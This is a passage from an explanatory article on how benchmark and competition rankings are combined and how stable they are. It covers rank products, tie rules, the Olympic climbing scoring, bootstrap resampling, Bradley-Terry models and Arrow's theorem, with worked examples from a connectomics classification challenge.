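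Heskes and colleagues found a faster route. The terms of the sum above get smaller as the rank grows, so integrals can bound the sum from above and below. The integrals have explicit solutions that a computer can evaluate in milliseconds, and the geometric mean of the two bounds is close to the exact answer. They applied this to a study of ageing with 9,047 genes and four datasets. For the top gene, the four ranks had a product of 9,282:

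| Method | p-value of the top gene |
|---|---|
| Exact count | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Upper bound | 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Lower bound | 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Geometric mean of the bounds | 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Gamma approximation | 52.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The exact count for the gene in 25th place took about two hours. *RankProd 2.0* (Del Carratore, Jankevics and colleagues, 2017) replaced the software's permutations with these bounds, which made a typical analysis about 500 times faster. It also added exact p-values for the rank sum, which has the same null distribution as the total of k dice with n faces each.

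### Five systems are not thousands of genes

Schirmer and colleagues used the rank product only to order the systems and did not calculate p-values for it. Readers may still want to know how unusual a rank product of 1.1 is, but the gene studies are a poor guide to that.

The interpretation of a rank product depends heavily on the number of competitors. A gene is very unlikely to rank first among 500 three times by luck, but a system would rank first among five on three independent metrics by luck once in 125 times. In a small field, the ranks also constrain each other. If one system ranks first on every metric, the other four share ranks 2 to 5, whose geometric mean is 3.3. An average system among those four would get about that value, compared with 2.6 for an average system when all five are equally good.

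The assumption that the lists are independent is a bigger problem. Suppose all five systems are equally good and the 16 metrics are independent, with no ties. The average logarithm of a system's ranks then has a mean of 0.957 and a standard deviation of 0.142, so about 95 per cent of rank products would fall between 2.0 and 3.4. But the challenge's metrics overlap heavily, which widens this range. If all 16 produced the same ranking, a system's rank product would equal its rank, and each whole number from 1 to 5 would be equally likely. With three independent metrics, about 94 per cent of rank products would fall between 1.4 and 4.3.

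S5's result in Task I shows how much this matters. S5 came first on 14 metrics and second on two, so the product of its ranks is 4. If the 16 metrics were independent, only 169 of the 5¹⁶ possible combinations of ranks would give a product of 4 or less, for a p-value of about 0.000000001. On AUC, sensitivity and specificity alone, S5 came first, second and first, for a product of 2. Four of the 125 possible combinations give a product of 2 or less, for a p-value of 0.03, and the chance that at least one of five equally good systems would have a product that low is 0.16. This calculation is still rough, because the three metrics are not fully independent.

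A low rank product over many overlapping metrics is therefore weak evidence by itself. This doesn't show that S5's lead was luck, since ranks ignore the size of the gaps and S5's accuracy of 0.68 was well ahead of the others. Independent test sets would be a better match for the biologists' repeats. If five systems were equally good, the probability that a given one came first on four unrelated datasets would be 1/625.

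### The challenge's ranking recomputed

Schirmer and colleagues published every system's place on every metric, so readers can recalculate the rank products. The main uncertainty is how they treated ties. One possibility is that tied systems share a rank and the next system gets the next number, as in 1, 2, 2, 3, 4. Under that rule, S2 comes second on eight metrics in Task I and third on the other eight, so its rank product is (2⁸ × 3⁸)^(1/16) = √6, or 2.45.

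The table compares the published values with this rule and with averaged ranks (1, 2.5, 2.5, 4, 5), and adds the mean rank.

| Task and system | Published rank product | Shared ranks, none skipped | Averaged ranks | Mean of averaged ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: S5 | 1.1 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.13 |
| I: S2 | 2.4 | 2.45 | 2.68 | 2.72 |
| I: S4 | 2.7 | 2.65 | 2.88 | 3.03 |
| I: S1 | 3.1 | 3.26 | 3.60 | 4.06 |
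| I: S3 | 3.6 | 3.56 | 4.03 | 4.06 |
| II: S5 | 1.3 | 1.32 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| II: S2 | 1.4 | 1.39 | 1.74 | 1.78 |
| II: S1 | 2.3 | 2.39 | 2.95 | 3.47 |
| II: S3 | 2.6 | 2.55 | 3.31 | 3.38 |
| II: S4 | 3.6 | 3.68 | 4.58 | 4.59 |

The organisers almost certainly did not skip ranks after a tie. S1 is never tied in Task I, so every rule that skips ranks gives it the same value, 3.60, which is far from the published 3.1. The rule without skipping comes close to every published value but does not match exactly. The largest difference is for S1 in Task I, 3.26 against 3.1, and a single different rank could explain it, such as a 2 instead of a 4 on one metric.

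Both tie rules give the published order in both tasks, but under the rule without skipping, a tie between two systems improves the score of any system ranked below them. S1 came last on accuracy in Task I but got rank 4 instead of 5 because S2 and S4 had tied for second place. Last place therefore hurts a system's score less on metrics with more ties.

Averaged ranks avoid this, because the ranks on each metric always add up to 15. But averaging raises the product of the tied ranks. Two systems that tie for first place get 1.5 each, which multiplies to 2.25, while ranks 1 and 2 multiply to 2. Giving both systems √2, about 1.41, would keep the product the same. The difference is noticeable only near the top, since two systems that tie for fourth place get 4.5 instead of 4.47. Heskes and colleagues describe breaking ties between genes at random instead. That suits a test on thousands of genes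 but not a competition, because chance could decide who wins a prize.

### Where the rank product and the mean rank disagree

S1 and S3 have the same mean rank in Task I, and S3's is slightly better in Task II, but the rank product puts S1 ahead in both tasks.

This is because S1 has more extreme ranks. In Task I, S1 came first on sensitivity and the false negative rate, second on the F1-score and the geometric mean, and last on 11 of the other 12 metrics. S3 never placed higher than third. S3 beat S1 on 12 of the 16 metrics, including accuracy and the AUC, but S1's few high places outweighed them. In Task II, S1 came first on all four metrics where it had done well in Task I.

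The trivial program from earlier, which calls every child a patient without using the brain scans, would do even better under this rule. If it had entered Task II and given every child the same probability, it would have come first on those four metrics, second on the AUC, and third on accuracy, informedness, precision, the false discovery rate and the published version of optimized precision. Even if it came last on every other metric, including the four for which its score is undefined, its rank product would be 2.36 if ties share a rank and no rank is skipped. That would put it third of six, ahead of S1, S3 and S4, and it would also be third if tied ranks were averaged.

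First place in Task II also depends on the choice of method. S5 and S2 tied for first on nine metrics. Of the other seven, S5 was ahead of S2 on three and behind on four, and their mean ranks are equal. S5 won on the rank product because it ranked first on the three metrics where it beat S2, while S2 ranked second, behind S1, on the four where it beat S5.

The result of a rank product also depends on which end of the list gets the number 1, which makes no difference to a sum of ranks. Chang, Lin and colleagues (2013) point this out in *Meta-analysis methods for combining multiple expression profiles*, a comparison of 12 ways to combine gene studies. Suppose the organisers had given the worst system 1 point and the best 5, multiplied the points and put the highest product first. On the seven metrics that separate them, S5 would have 5³ × 3⁴ = 10,125 and S2 would have 4⁶ × 3 = 12,288, so S2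 would have won Task II. In Task I, S3 would have moved ahead of S1. Organisers should consider which direction they want, because counting from the top rewards excellent results, while counting from the bottom punishes terrible ones.

### How a newcomer can reverse two others

The order of two systems can depend on a third, as with the tests on mean ranks. Suppose we compare systems A and B on three metrics, and A ranks above B on the first two.

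| | Metric 1 | Metric 2 | Metric 3 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, without C | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B, without C | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| A, with C | 2 | 2 | 3 | 12 |
| B, with C | 3 | 3 | 1 | 9 |

A leads B until system C enters, which is best on the first two metrics and second on the third. B then leads A. (C itself comes first, with a product of 2.)

The mean rank goes from favouring A to a tie. A new classifier changes the gap in mean rank between the two only on metrics where it ranks between them. It also changes the ratio of their rank products when it beats both, because going from 1st to 2nd doubles the rank, while going from 2nd to 3rd multiplies it by only 1.5.

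This happened in Task II of the challenge, where S1 beat both S5 and S2 on four metrics and never placed between them. The table omits the nine metrics on which S5 and S2 tied.

| Task II metric | S5 | S2 | S5 without S1 | S2 without S1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| False negative rate | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| F1-score | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Geometric mean | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| AUC | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
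| False positive rate | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Specificity | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Product | 81 | 192 | 16 | 12 |

Without S1, S2 would have won Task II. S5 won because S1, whose accuracy was below chance, took four first places that would otherwise have gone to S2. S5 and S2 have equal mean ranks with or without S1.

### Multiplied ranks at the Tokyo Olympics

The best-known use of the rule is in sport. At the Tokyo 2020 Games, climbers competed in three disciplines: speed, bouldering (short, difficult climbs without ropes) and lead (climbing as high as possible on a long wall). Men and women each had only one set of medals, so officials multiplied each climber's three ranks. The table below shows the results of the men's final from Stinson and Stinson, with an added last column for the products as they would have been if Jakob Schubert had not taken part.

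| Climber | Speed | Bouldering | Lead | Product | Sum | Product without Schubert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ginés López | 1 | 7 | 4 | 28 | 12 | 18 |
| Coleman | 6 | 1 | 5 | 30 | 12 | 24 |
| Schubert | 7 | 5 | 1 | 35 | 13 | |
| Narasaki | 2 | 3 | 6 | 36 | 11 | 30 |
| M. Mawem | 3 | 2 | 7 | 42 | 12 | 36 |
| Ondra | 4 | 6 | 2 | 48 | 12 | 20 |
| Duffy | 5 | 4 | 3 | 60 | 12 | 40 |

The medals went to the three men who each won a discipline. Adding the ranks would have put Narasaki first and Schubert last, although their sums differ by only two points.

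Without Schubert, Ondra would have moved from sixth place to second. The rule was even more sensitive to the order of the top two in lead. If Schubert and Ondra had swapped first and second place there, Ondra's product would have been 4 × 6 × 1 = 24, and he would have won the gold medal instead of finishing sixth.

In *An Examination of Olympic Sport Climbing Competition Format and Scoring System*, Nguyen, Butler and Matthews (2021) looked for such reversals at the 2018 Youth Olympics, which used the same rule. They removed one woman at a time and recalculated the results. The order of the others changed in 14 of 21 cases in qualification and three of six in the final. In the final, Meul came fourth and Krasovskaia fifth. If Krasovskaia had not competed, Meul would have won silver with the same climbs.

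They also studied what happens when two of the disciplines test similar skills, as bouldering and lead do. In 10,000 simulated finals with eight climbers, they made the ranks in bouldering and lead identical and the ranks in speed independent of both. The winner of the two matching disciplines took gold 90.3 per cent of the time, and the winner of speed 20.5 per cent. These percentages add up to more than 100 because one climber sometimes won all three disciplines. Duplicate metrics have the same effect in a benchmark, because a single strength can earn a classifier several first places.

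The real results were consistent with this. In the women's qualification round in Tokyo, the final order was clearly related to the ranks in bouldering and lead. No relation to the ranks in speed was detectable, but with only 20 climbers, that estimate was very imprecise. At the 2024 Games, speed was a separate medal event, and the combined event covered only bouldering and lead.

### When it makes sense to reward top places

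Stinson and Stinson found no official explanation for the Olympic rule, but they mention a plausible one, which is that no speed specialist was likely to reach the final under the earlier system of adding ranks, and multiplying them gave specialists a chance. In the qualification round, Aleksandra Miroslaw came first in speed, 20th in bouldering and 19th in lead. She finished seventh of 20 and advanced. With added ranks she would have tied for 16th. In the final she set a world record in speed and finished last in the other two disciplines.

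Whether that is a good result depends on the purpose of the competition. If the aim was to have the best speed climbers in the final, the rule worked. Stinson and Stinson argue that a combined event should find the best all-round athlete, and for that purpose the rule gives too much weight to a single win. Nguyen and colleagues give an extreme example with 20 climbers, in which a climber who finishes 1st, 20th and 20th has a product of 400 and beats one who finishes 10th three times, with a product of 1,000.

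Chang and colleagues distinguish similar aims in gene research, where a researcher may want genes that change in every study, in most studies, or in at least one. The last aim is reasonable when the studies look at different tissues, because a gene that matters in only one tissue may still be worth knowing about. Rewarding top places also makes sense when the ranking is only a first filter. A laboratory can test its top candidates again, so it loses some time on a false lead but may never test a gene that the filter missed.

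Similar reasons could apply to a benchmark. Organisers who choose ten of 50 systems for a second round may want to include specialists, as may someone who plans to combine systems with different strengths. In both cases a first place has to reflect a real ability, which S1's first places on sensitivity do not.

For a final ranking of systems that will each be used alone, the mean rank is usually better than the rank product. Hong and colleagues note that the sum of the ranks puts more weight on consistency and is slightly less sensitive to outliers. But the mean rank can hide a serious weakness too. Among five systems, one with ranks 1, 1 and 5 on three metrics has a mean rank of 2.33 and beats one with ranks 2, 3 and 3. If the first system came fifth on sensitivity and misses most patients, a clinic could not use it. Organisers can deal with this by setting a minimum score on each essential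 metric before ranking the systems.

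## How stable the final order is, and other ways to report it

If S1 had stayed out of the connectomics challenge, S2 would have won Task II. The order can also change with the same entrants if the organisers test them on other cases or apply another ranking rule to the same scores. A larger test set reduces the effect of which cases were chosen, but two rules can give different orders on a million cases as easily as on 50.

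### The same scores under another rule

The best-known evidence on ranking rules comes from medical imaging. In *Why rankings of biomedical image analysis competitions should be interpreted with care*, Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues (2018) catalogued 150 challenges, with 549 tasks, held by the end of 2016. Organisers published a final ranking for 39 per cent of the tasks, and they used ten methods to merge several metrics into one rank.

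The researchers then obtained the scores for every test case in 56 tasks from 2015 and ranked the entrants again. All were segmentation tasks, in which a system marks the outline of an organ or tumour in a scan. Three metrics were common enough to compare:

- the Dice coefficient, which measures how far the marked area overlaps with the correct one;
- the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest gap between the two outlines;
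- the 95 per cent Hausdorff distance, which ignores the most extreme gaps.

The rules also differed in how they combined the cases. Most organisers averaged each system's scores over all cases and then ranked the systems, while others ranked the systems on each case and then averaged the ranks. If system A scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 on three cases and system B scores 0.8 on all of them, B has the higher average score (0.80 against 0.63) but A has the better average rank (1.33 against 1.67). Either method can use the median instead of the mean.

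Maier-Hein and colleagues compare two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in reversed order, divided by the total number of pairs. It equals 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. Tau can be high even when the winner changes. With five systems, swapping any two adjacent systems gives a tau of 0.8, whether they are first and second or fourth and fifth.

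In *How to Exploit Weaknesses in Biomedical Challenge Design and Organization*, Reinke, Eisenmann and colleagues (2018), from the same group, separately counted how often the winner changed when they applied 12 rules to 45 of the 2015 tasks. The table shows who won one task with 13 entrants, A1 to A13, and where A1 finished when it lost.

| How the rule combines cases | Dice | Hausdorff | 95% Hausdorff |
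|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score, then rank | A1 | A5 (A1 11th) | A6 (A1 4th) |
| Median score, then rank | A1 | A6 (A1 10th) | A1 |
| Rank per case, then mean | A1 | A5 (A1 10th) | A6 (A1 2nd) |
| Rank per case, then median | A1 | A6 (A1 11th) | A1 |

The most common rule ranks algorithms by their mean Dice score. In 93 per cent of the tasks, at least one other rule produced a different winner. On average, the winner under the most common rule came first under only 28 per cent of the variations. But only 16 per cent of the algorithms that lost under the most common rule won under any other.

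Much of this comes from the metrics. Dice measures overlap and the Hausdorff distance measures worst error, so a system can do well on one and poorly on the other. Even the Hausdorff distance and its 95 per cent version can disagree. In one task, the system that came last of ten on the original version came first on the 95 per cent version. When Reinke and colleagues kept the metric fixed and changed only how the rule combined the cases, the winner stayed the same in 67 per cent of tasks for Dice, 24 per cent for the Hausdorff distance and 31 per cent for its 95 per cent version. Changes of winner under a fixed metric are harder to justify on the grounds that the rankings answer different questions.

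Maier-Hein and colleagues found that rankings by Dice score were more stable under resampling when organisers used means rather than medians, and when they averaged scores before ranking. Stability alone is a weak reason to choose a rule, because a stable rule can ignore performance, as alphabetical order does. The reasons given earlier for preferring a mean or a median should come first.

A ranking rule also has to deal with missing results. Some challenges ignored them, so an entrant could gain by not submitting difficult cases. In the 2015 data, a quarter of the 419 losing algorithms would have come first if their teams had withheld every result with a Dice score below 0.5. Reinke and colleagues recommend giving a missing result the worst possible score or the last rank, and publishing the whole design beforehand. About 40 per cent of the organisers they consulted had not published theirs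 in full beforehand.

### Resampling the test cases

To find out how much an order depends on the test cases, organisers can use the bootstrap, which imitates the drawing of new test sets by sampling from the existing one. The software described by Wiesenfarth, Reinke and colleagues (2021), in *Methods and open-source toolkit for analyzing and visualizing challenge results*, called challengeR, automates the procedure:

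1. Make a table with one row per test case, containing every system's result on that case.
2. Draw rows at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original table. Some cases will appear several times and others not at all.
3. Run the entire ranking procedure on the drawn rows, including the rule for ties.
4. Record each system's rank.
5. Repeat this about 1,000 times, then report how often each system took each place and the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of its ranks.

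In the connectomics challenge, each row would hold one child's true class and the five systems' labels and probabilities. Each child's results would stay together because some children may be difficult for every system. The organisers would draw 25 patients and 25 controls separately to keep the classes equal, then compute the 16 metrics from the 50 drawn rows, rank the systems on each metric and calculate the rank products.

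The procedure must resample children, not the 500 subset scores. Suppose again that S5 correctly classifies 15 children that S2 gets wrong, and S2 correctly classifies nine that S5 gets wrong. In a bootstrap sample of 50 children, S2 would overtake S5 on accuracy about 9 per cent of the time. In the organisers' subsets of 40 different children, this would happen only about 0.2 per cent of the time, because each subset leaves out just ten children. For a benchmark of learning algorithms across many datasets, the procedure should resample datasets, after averaging each dataset's scores over splits.

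Rankings in real challenges range from very stable to nearly arbitrary. In the bootstrap by Maier-Hein and colleagues, first place was stable in 21 per cent of tasks when they ranked by Dice, and in 11 and 9 per cent when they ranked by the two Hausdorff distances. Small test sets are probably part of the reason, since the median size across all tasks in their catalogue was 20 cases. By contrast, in the *CrossMoDA 2021 challenge*, which tested segmentation of a tumour near the inner ear, the same algorithm won in all 1,000 bootstrap samples.

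Wiesenfarth and colleagues compared two tasks from one competition with 19 entrants. In the task with many test cases, the winner came first in every bootstrap sample. In the other, which had only ten test cases, the middle 95 per cent of the fifth-placed system's bootstrap ranks ran from 4 to 13. They also built two artificial challenges that rank five systems in the same order, although each system is clearly better than the next in one challenge and all five are equally good in the other. Bootstrapping reveals this difference, which the rankings alone do not show.

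### What the bootstrap cannot show

The share of bootstrap samples that a system wins is not the probability that it is the best. The bootstrap resamples the observed results as if they were the truth, so a lead that arose by luck carries over to the bootstrap samples. Even if two systems are equally good, in about one challenge in five one of them will lead in more than 90 per cent of the bootstrap samples.

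Bootstrap ranges for ranks are also least reliable when systems are nearly equal, because a tiny change in score can move a system several places. Wiesenfarth and colleagues warn that with few cases, the bootstrap may be a poor guide to how the results would really vary. Resampling ten scans cannot add kinds of patient missing from the sample, such as patients from another hospital. If the test set has several images per patient, the organisers need to resample patients rather than individual images.

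The bootstrap also doesn't account for random variation in training, or test whether the ranking rule is sound. For example, a program that labels every child a patient would come first on sensitivity in every bootstrap sample.

A significance test and a bootstrap analysis of the ranking may give different impressions of the same results. In the preprint of their 2018 study, *Is the winner really the best?*, Maier-Hein and colleagues mention tasks where the winner differed highly significantly from the runner-up but the bootstrap ranking varied widely, and tasks where the reverse was true. This can happen when the test and the ranking summarize the results differently, as a signed-rank test and a ranking by means do.

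### Counting significant wins

Organisers can rank systems by the results of pairwise tests instead of by average score. Each test compares two systems' scores across all the independent units. A system gets one point for every rival it significantly beats and loses one for every rival that significantly beats it. Voting theorists call this Copeland's method, although their version decides each pairing by a majority of voters instead of a significance test.

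For example, among the four time-series classifiers from the section on the Wilcoxon test, MultiROCKET beat all three others and H-InceptionTime beat InceptionTime at the uncorrected 0.05 level. Their scores, wins minus losses, are therefore 3 for MultiROCKET, 0 for H-InceptionTime, −1 for ROCKET and −2 for InceptionTime. ROCKET ranks above InceptionTime although the two did not differ significantly.

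*The Medical Segmentation Decathlon*, a competition with ten segmentation tasks, used a simpler version that counts only wins. Its organisers chose this because the number of cases varied widely between tasks, and ranks put all the tasks on the same scale. But tasks with fewer cases still produce fewer significant wins and more ties. In some bootstrap samples of the ten-case task above, no system significantly beat any other, so all 19 shared first place.

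The order also depends on which classifiers are compared. Adding one that is significantly worse than B, but not significantly worse than A, gives B an extra point even though the results for A and B haven't changed.

The same counting works without tests if each metric counts as one vote. In Task I of the connectomics challenge, S5 beats every rival on most metrics, followed by S2, S4, S3 and S1, which reverses the last two places in the published ranking. In Task II, S2 beats each of the other four and would have won. However, it beats S5 by only four metrics to three, with nine ties, and that majority depends on redundant metrics. Removing the exact complements makes the count 3 to 2, and also removing the geometric mean, which nearly repeats the F1-score, makes it 2 to 2.

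### Bradley-Terry models

A Bradley-Terry model also starts from wins, but it estimates how strong each system is. It was designed for tournaments. The input is the number of times each system beat each other system, usually with one match per dataset. The model gives system i a positive strength wᵢ such that

Pr(i beats j) = wᵢ / (wᵢ + wⱼ).

If A has a strength of 3 and B a strength of 1, A should win on three quarters of datasets. Sorting by strength always gives a complete order. A system that failed to run on some datasets has fewer matches, so nobody has to invent its missing scores.

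*A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* adds a probability distribution for each strength. In an example with five classifiers on 20 datasets, the estimated probability that XGBoost beats LightGBM, another version of the same tree-based method, on a dataset was 0.51 (89 per cent interval 0.40 to 0.63). The probability that XGBoost beats a single decision tree was 0.83 (0.76 to 0.90). The paper treats two algorithms as practically equivalent if the probability that one beats the other is between 0.45 and 0.55. For XGBoost and LightGBM, about half of the distribution fell in that range, so the data established neither a difference nor equivalence.

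The paper compares the model with corrected pairwise signed-rank tests. It counts a difference as found when the model gives at least a 95 per cent probability that one algorithm is better.

| Size of each comparison | Pairs examined | Found only by the model | Found only by the Wilcoxon tests | Complete orders that agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 algorithms, 20 datasets | 100 | 21 | 1 | 2 of 10 |
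| 10 algorithms, 50 datasets | 450 | 126 | 6 | 0 of 10 |
| 5 algorithms, 100 datasets | 50 | 6 | 1 | 1 of 5 |
| 16 algorithms, 132 datasets | 120 | 21 | 1 | 0 of 1 |

Finding more differences is an advantage only if the differences are real, and these comparisons have no known right answer. The Wilcoxon tests were also corrected for multiple comparisons, while the model was not. The orders disagree partly because, for the Wilcoxon procedure, the paper ranked the algorithms by median accuracy.

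The model also gave more confident results for a pair when the analysis included more algorithms, probably because it treats all matches as independent. Five algorithms on 20 datasets produce 200 matches, but one unusual dataset can affect ten of them. The matches therefore appear to provide more evidence than 20 independent datasets can.

The paper concluded that its 90 per cent intervals were too narrow, because fewer than half of the win rates observed on new datasets fell inside them. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because in the smallest comparisons each observed rate came from only ten new datasets. If the true rate is 0.7, a rate observed on ten datasets has a standard error of about 0.14, so even a perfectly calibrated interval 0.2 wide would contain the observed rate only about half the time. The average predictions were accurate to within about 0.02.

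Each run takes under half a second. The main drawback is that a win by 0.001 counts as much as a win by 0.1. To reduce this problem, the paper suggests calling a result a tie when two averages differ by less than 0.4 times the standard deviation across folds.

### Confidence intervals for ranks

A list of places looks exact even when the data leave several orders open. Organisers can give each system a range of places instead, and choose the ranges so that all of them are correct together with 95 per cent probability. One way to do this needs only valid pairwise tests with a correction that controls the family-wise error rate:

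- the best possible place is 1 plus the number of systems that are significantly better;
- the worst possible place is the total number of systems minus the number that are significantly worse.

If none of the significant results is wrong, every range contains the system's true place. The correction ensures that all the ranges are right at least 95 per cent of the time. For the four time-series classifiers, the Bonferroni correction requires a p-value of at most 0.05/6, or 0.0083. Only MultiROCKET's wins over ROCKET and InceptionTime meet this threshold.

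| Classifier | Significantly better rivals | Significantly worse rivals | Range of places |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiROCKET | 0 | 2 | 1 to 2 |
| ROCKET | 1 | 0 | 2 to 4 |
| H-InceptionTime | 0 | 0 | 1 to 4 |
| InceptionTime | 1 | 0 | 2 to 4 |

The ranges refer to whatever order the tests address. If the benchmark ranks by mean accuracy, the tests should compare means.

Small benchmarks get very wide ranges. For accuracy in Task I of the connectomics challenge, each of the ten pairwise tests would need a p-value of at most 0.005. The largest gap is between S5 and S1, with about 34 and 25 right answers. S1 probably found one more patient than S5, which would mean that S5 missed at least one child whom S1 got right. Among the children whom only one of the two got right, the best possible split for S5 is then 10 to 1, with a p-value of 0.012. All five systems would therefore get a range from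 1 to 5. This is disappointing for a competition, but it describes what 50 children can show about the order more accurately than the places 1 to 5 do.

### Why no way of merging rankings satisfies every demand

Even without statistical uncertainty, rankings by several metrics can conflict in ways no rule fully resolves. If three metrics rank three systems, from best to worst, as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then A beats B on two metrics, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. These pairwise majorities form a cycle, so they give no winner.

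In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a general result about such conflicts. For benchmarks, it concerns four demands on a rule that turns the rankings by several metrics into one:

1. The rule always produces a complete and consistent order, whatever the metrics say.
2. If every metric places A above B, the final order does too.
3. The final order of A and B depends only on how each metric orders those two.
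4. No single metric determines the order regardless of the others.

With three or more systems, no rule can meet all four demands. The rank product and the mean rank violate the third, so adding a system can reverse the order of two others. Pairwise majorities violate the first. Ranking by one primary metric violates only the fourth.

That last violation is much less serious in a benchmark than in an election. Arrow's fourth condition rules out a dictator in order to protect voters, but metrics have no interests to protect. If one metric matches the purpose of the benchmark, it is reasonable to rank the classifiers by that metric alone.

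The theorem allows a rule that can fail on some combinations of rankings to work perfectly well on the combination at hand, as pairwise majorities do in Task I. It does not imply that every ranking is arbitrary or that all rules are equally good. The theorem applies only to rules that use rankings alone. An average of scores keeps the order of A and B the same when C enters, provided that C's scores do not affect the scale, but the organisers have to decide how many points on one metric equal one point on another.

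### Leaving some systems unranked

A partial order relaxes the first demand by allowing two systems to remain unordered. The simplest version is the Pareto front, the set of systems for which no other system is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. In Task I, S5 has higher median sensitivity, specificity and AUC than S2, S3 and S4. S1 has a higher median sensitivity than S5, so the front consists of S1 and S5. In Task II, it consists of S1, S2 and S5.

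This avoids choosing weights, but the front can include systems nobody would want. The program that calls every child a patient would be on it because its sensitivity is perfect.

The front can also become very large when a benchmark has many datasets, because a system stays on it unless a single rival matches or beats it on every dataset. Jansen and colleagues therefore propose the GSD-front, named after generalised stochastic dominance. They treat the datasets as a sample and compare the whole distribution of each classifier's results. Their example includes these two classifiers, with accuracy and training speed on four datasets:

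| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | Dataset 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 0.75, slow | 0.85, fast | 0.91, fast | 0.96, slow |
| Classifier B | 0.99, slow | 0.91, fast | 0.85, fast | 0.75, slow |

Each classifier wins on two datasets, so both are on the Pareto front. But if the four datasets are equally typical of future problems, it does not matter which result came from which dataset. The two sets of results are then identical except that B has an accuracy of 0.99 where A has 0.96, so B dominates A and only B stays on the GSD-front.

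B dominates A if B's results are worth at least as much as A's on average under every reasonable way of valuing them, and more under at least one. A reasonable valuation must assign a higher value to better results on each metric. It must also reflect the size of a difference where that size is meaningful, as with accuracy. For a metric such as "slow, medium, fast", it needs to reflect only the order.

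Jansen and colleagues compared seven classifiers on 80 datasets by accuracy, training time and prediction time. All seven were on the Pareto front, but only random forests, single decision trees and nearest neighbours were on the GSD-front. Surprisingly, the single tree dominated four others, including XGBoost. The results came from OpenML, where users upload runs with varying settings, and Jansen and colleagues note that this can make the results unrepresentative.

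The method includes a test of whether a classifier belongs on the front. For a support vector machine, the test ruled out dominance by four of the six rivals, and this result would have held even if the results on up to seven of the 80 datasets had been changed arbitrarily. The test could not rule out dominance by the single tree or by logistic regression. The method needs more computation than the others because each test solves large optimisation problems many times. It may also leave several systems undominated, which is useful to someone choosing a tool but does not decide who wins a competition.

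### Newer benchmarks and their rules

Recent benchmarks still differ widely in how they combine results. *Quantitative evaluation of methods to analyze motion changes in single-particle experiments*, which reports a challenge on tracking moving particles, combines its metrics with the mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by each rank. The mean reciprocal rank rewards first places even more than the rank product does. Dropping from first to second changes the score ten times as much as dropping from fourth to fifth, compared with about three times on the logarithmic scale of the rank product. With four metrics, a method that comes first once and tenth three times scores higher (0.325) than one that always comes fourth (0.25).

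Jaswanth, Gavin and colleagues (2026), in *REACH*, test ten methods for finding rare cancer cells among many healthy ones, using ten datasets with 359,739 cells. They base their main ranking on median average precision instead of merging metrics. Average precision is higher when a method places the cancer cells nearer the top of a list. They report other metrics, running time and behaviour on data without cancer cells alongside this score. They also separate the published methods from simple baselines and from a model trained on the correct labels, so readers can see how far a method is above chance and how much room for improvement remains.

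REACH removes failed runs before taking the median, which again raises the problem of missing results. CaSee, which scores cells as cancerous or normal, has a median of 0.512, or 0.606 without 20 degenerate test units. FiRE, the strongest published method designed for rare cells, has a median of 0.313, so CaSee leads it either way, and reporting both CaSee medians lets readers check this.

The ranking depends much more on the task. No method was best for every type of tumour. In the main test, the healthy cells included immune cells and other types that differ greatly from the cancer cells. When the healthy cells came only from the same tissue lineage as the cancer cells, nine of the ten methods fell to nearly chance level.

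Each method in REACH has 1,125 test units, but the main ranking uses only eight tumour datasets. A bootstrap should resample those eight datasets to estimate whether the order would hold for new ones. Ten methods form 45 pairs, and with a Bonferroni correction, a signed-rank test on dataset averages needs at least 11 datasets to detect a significant difference between any pair.
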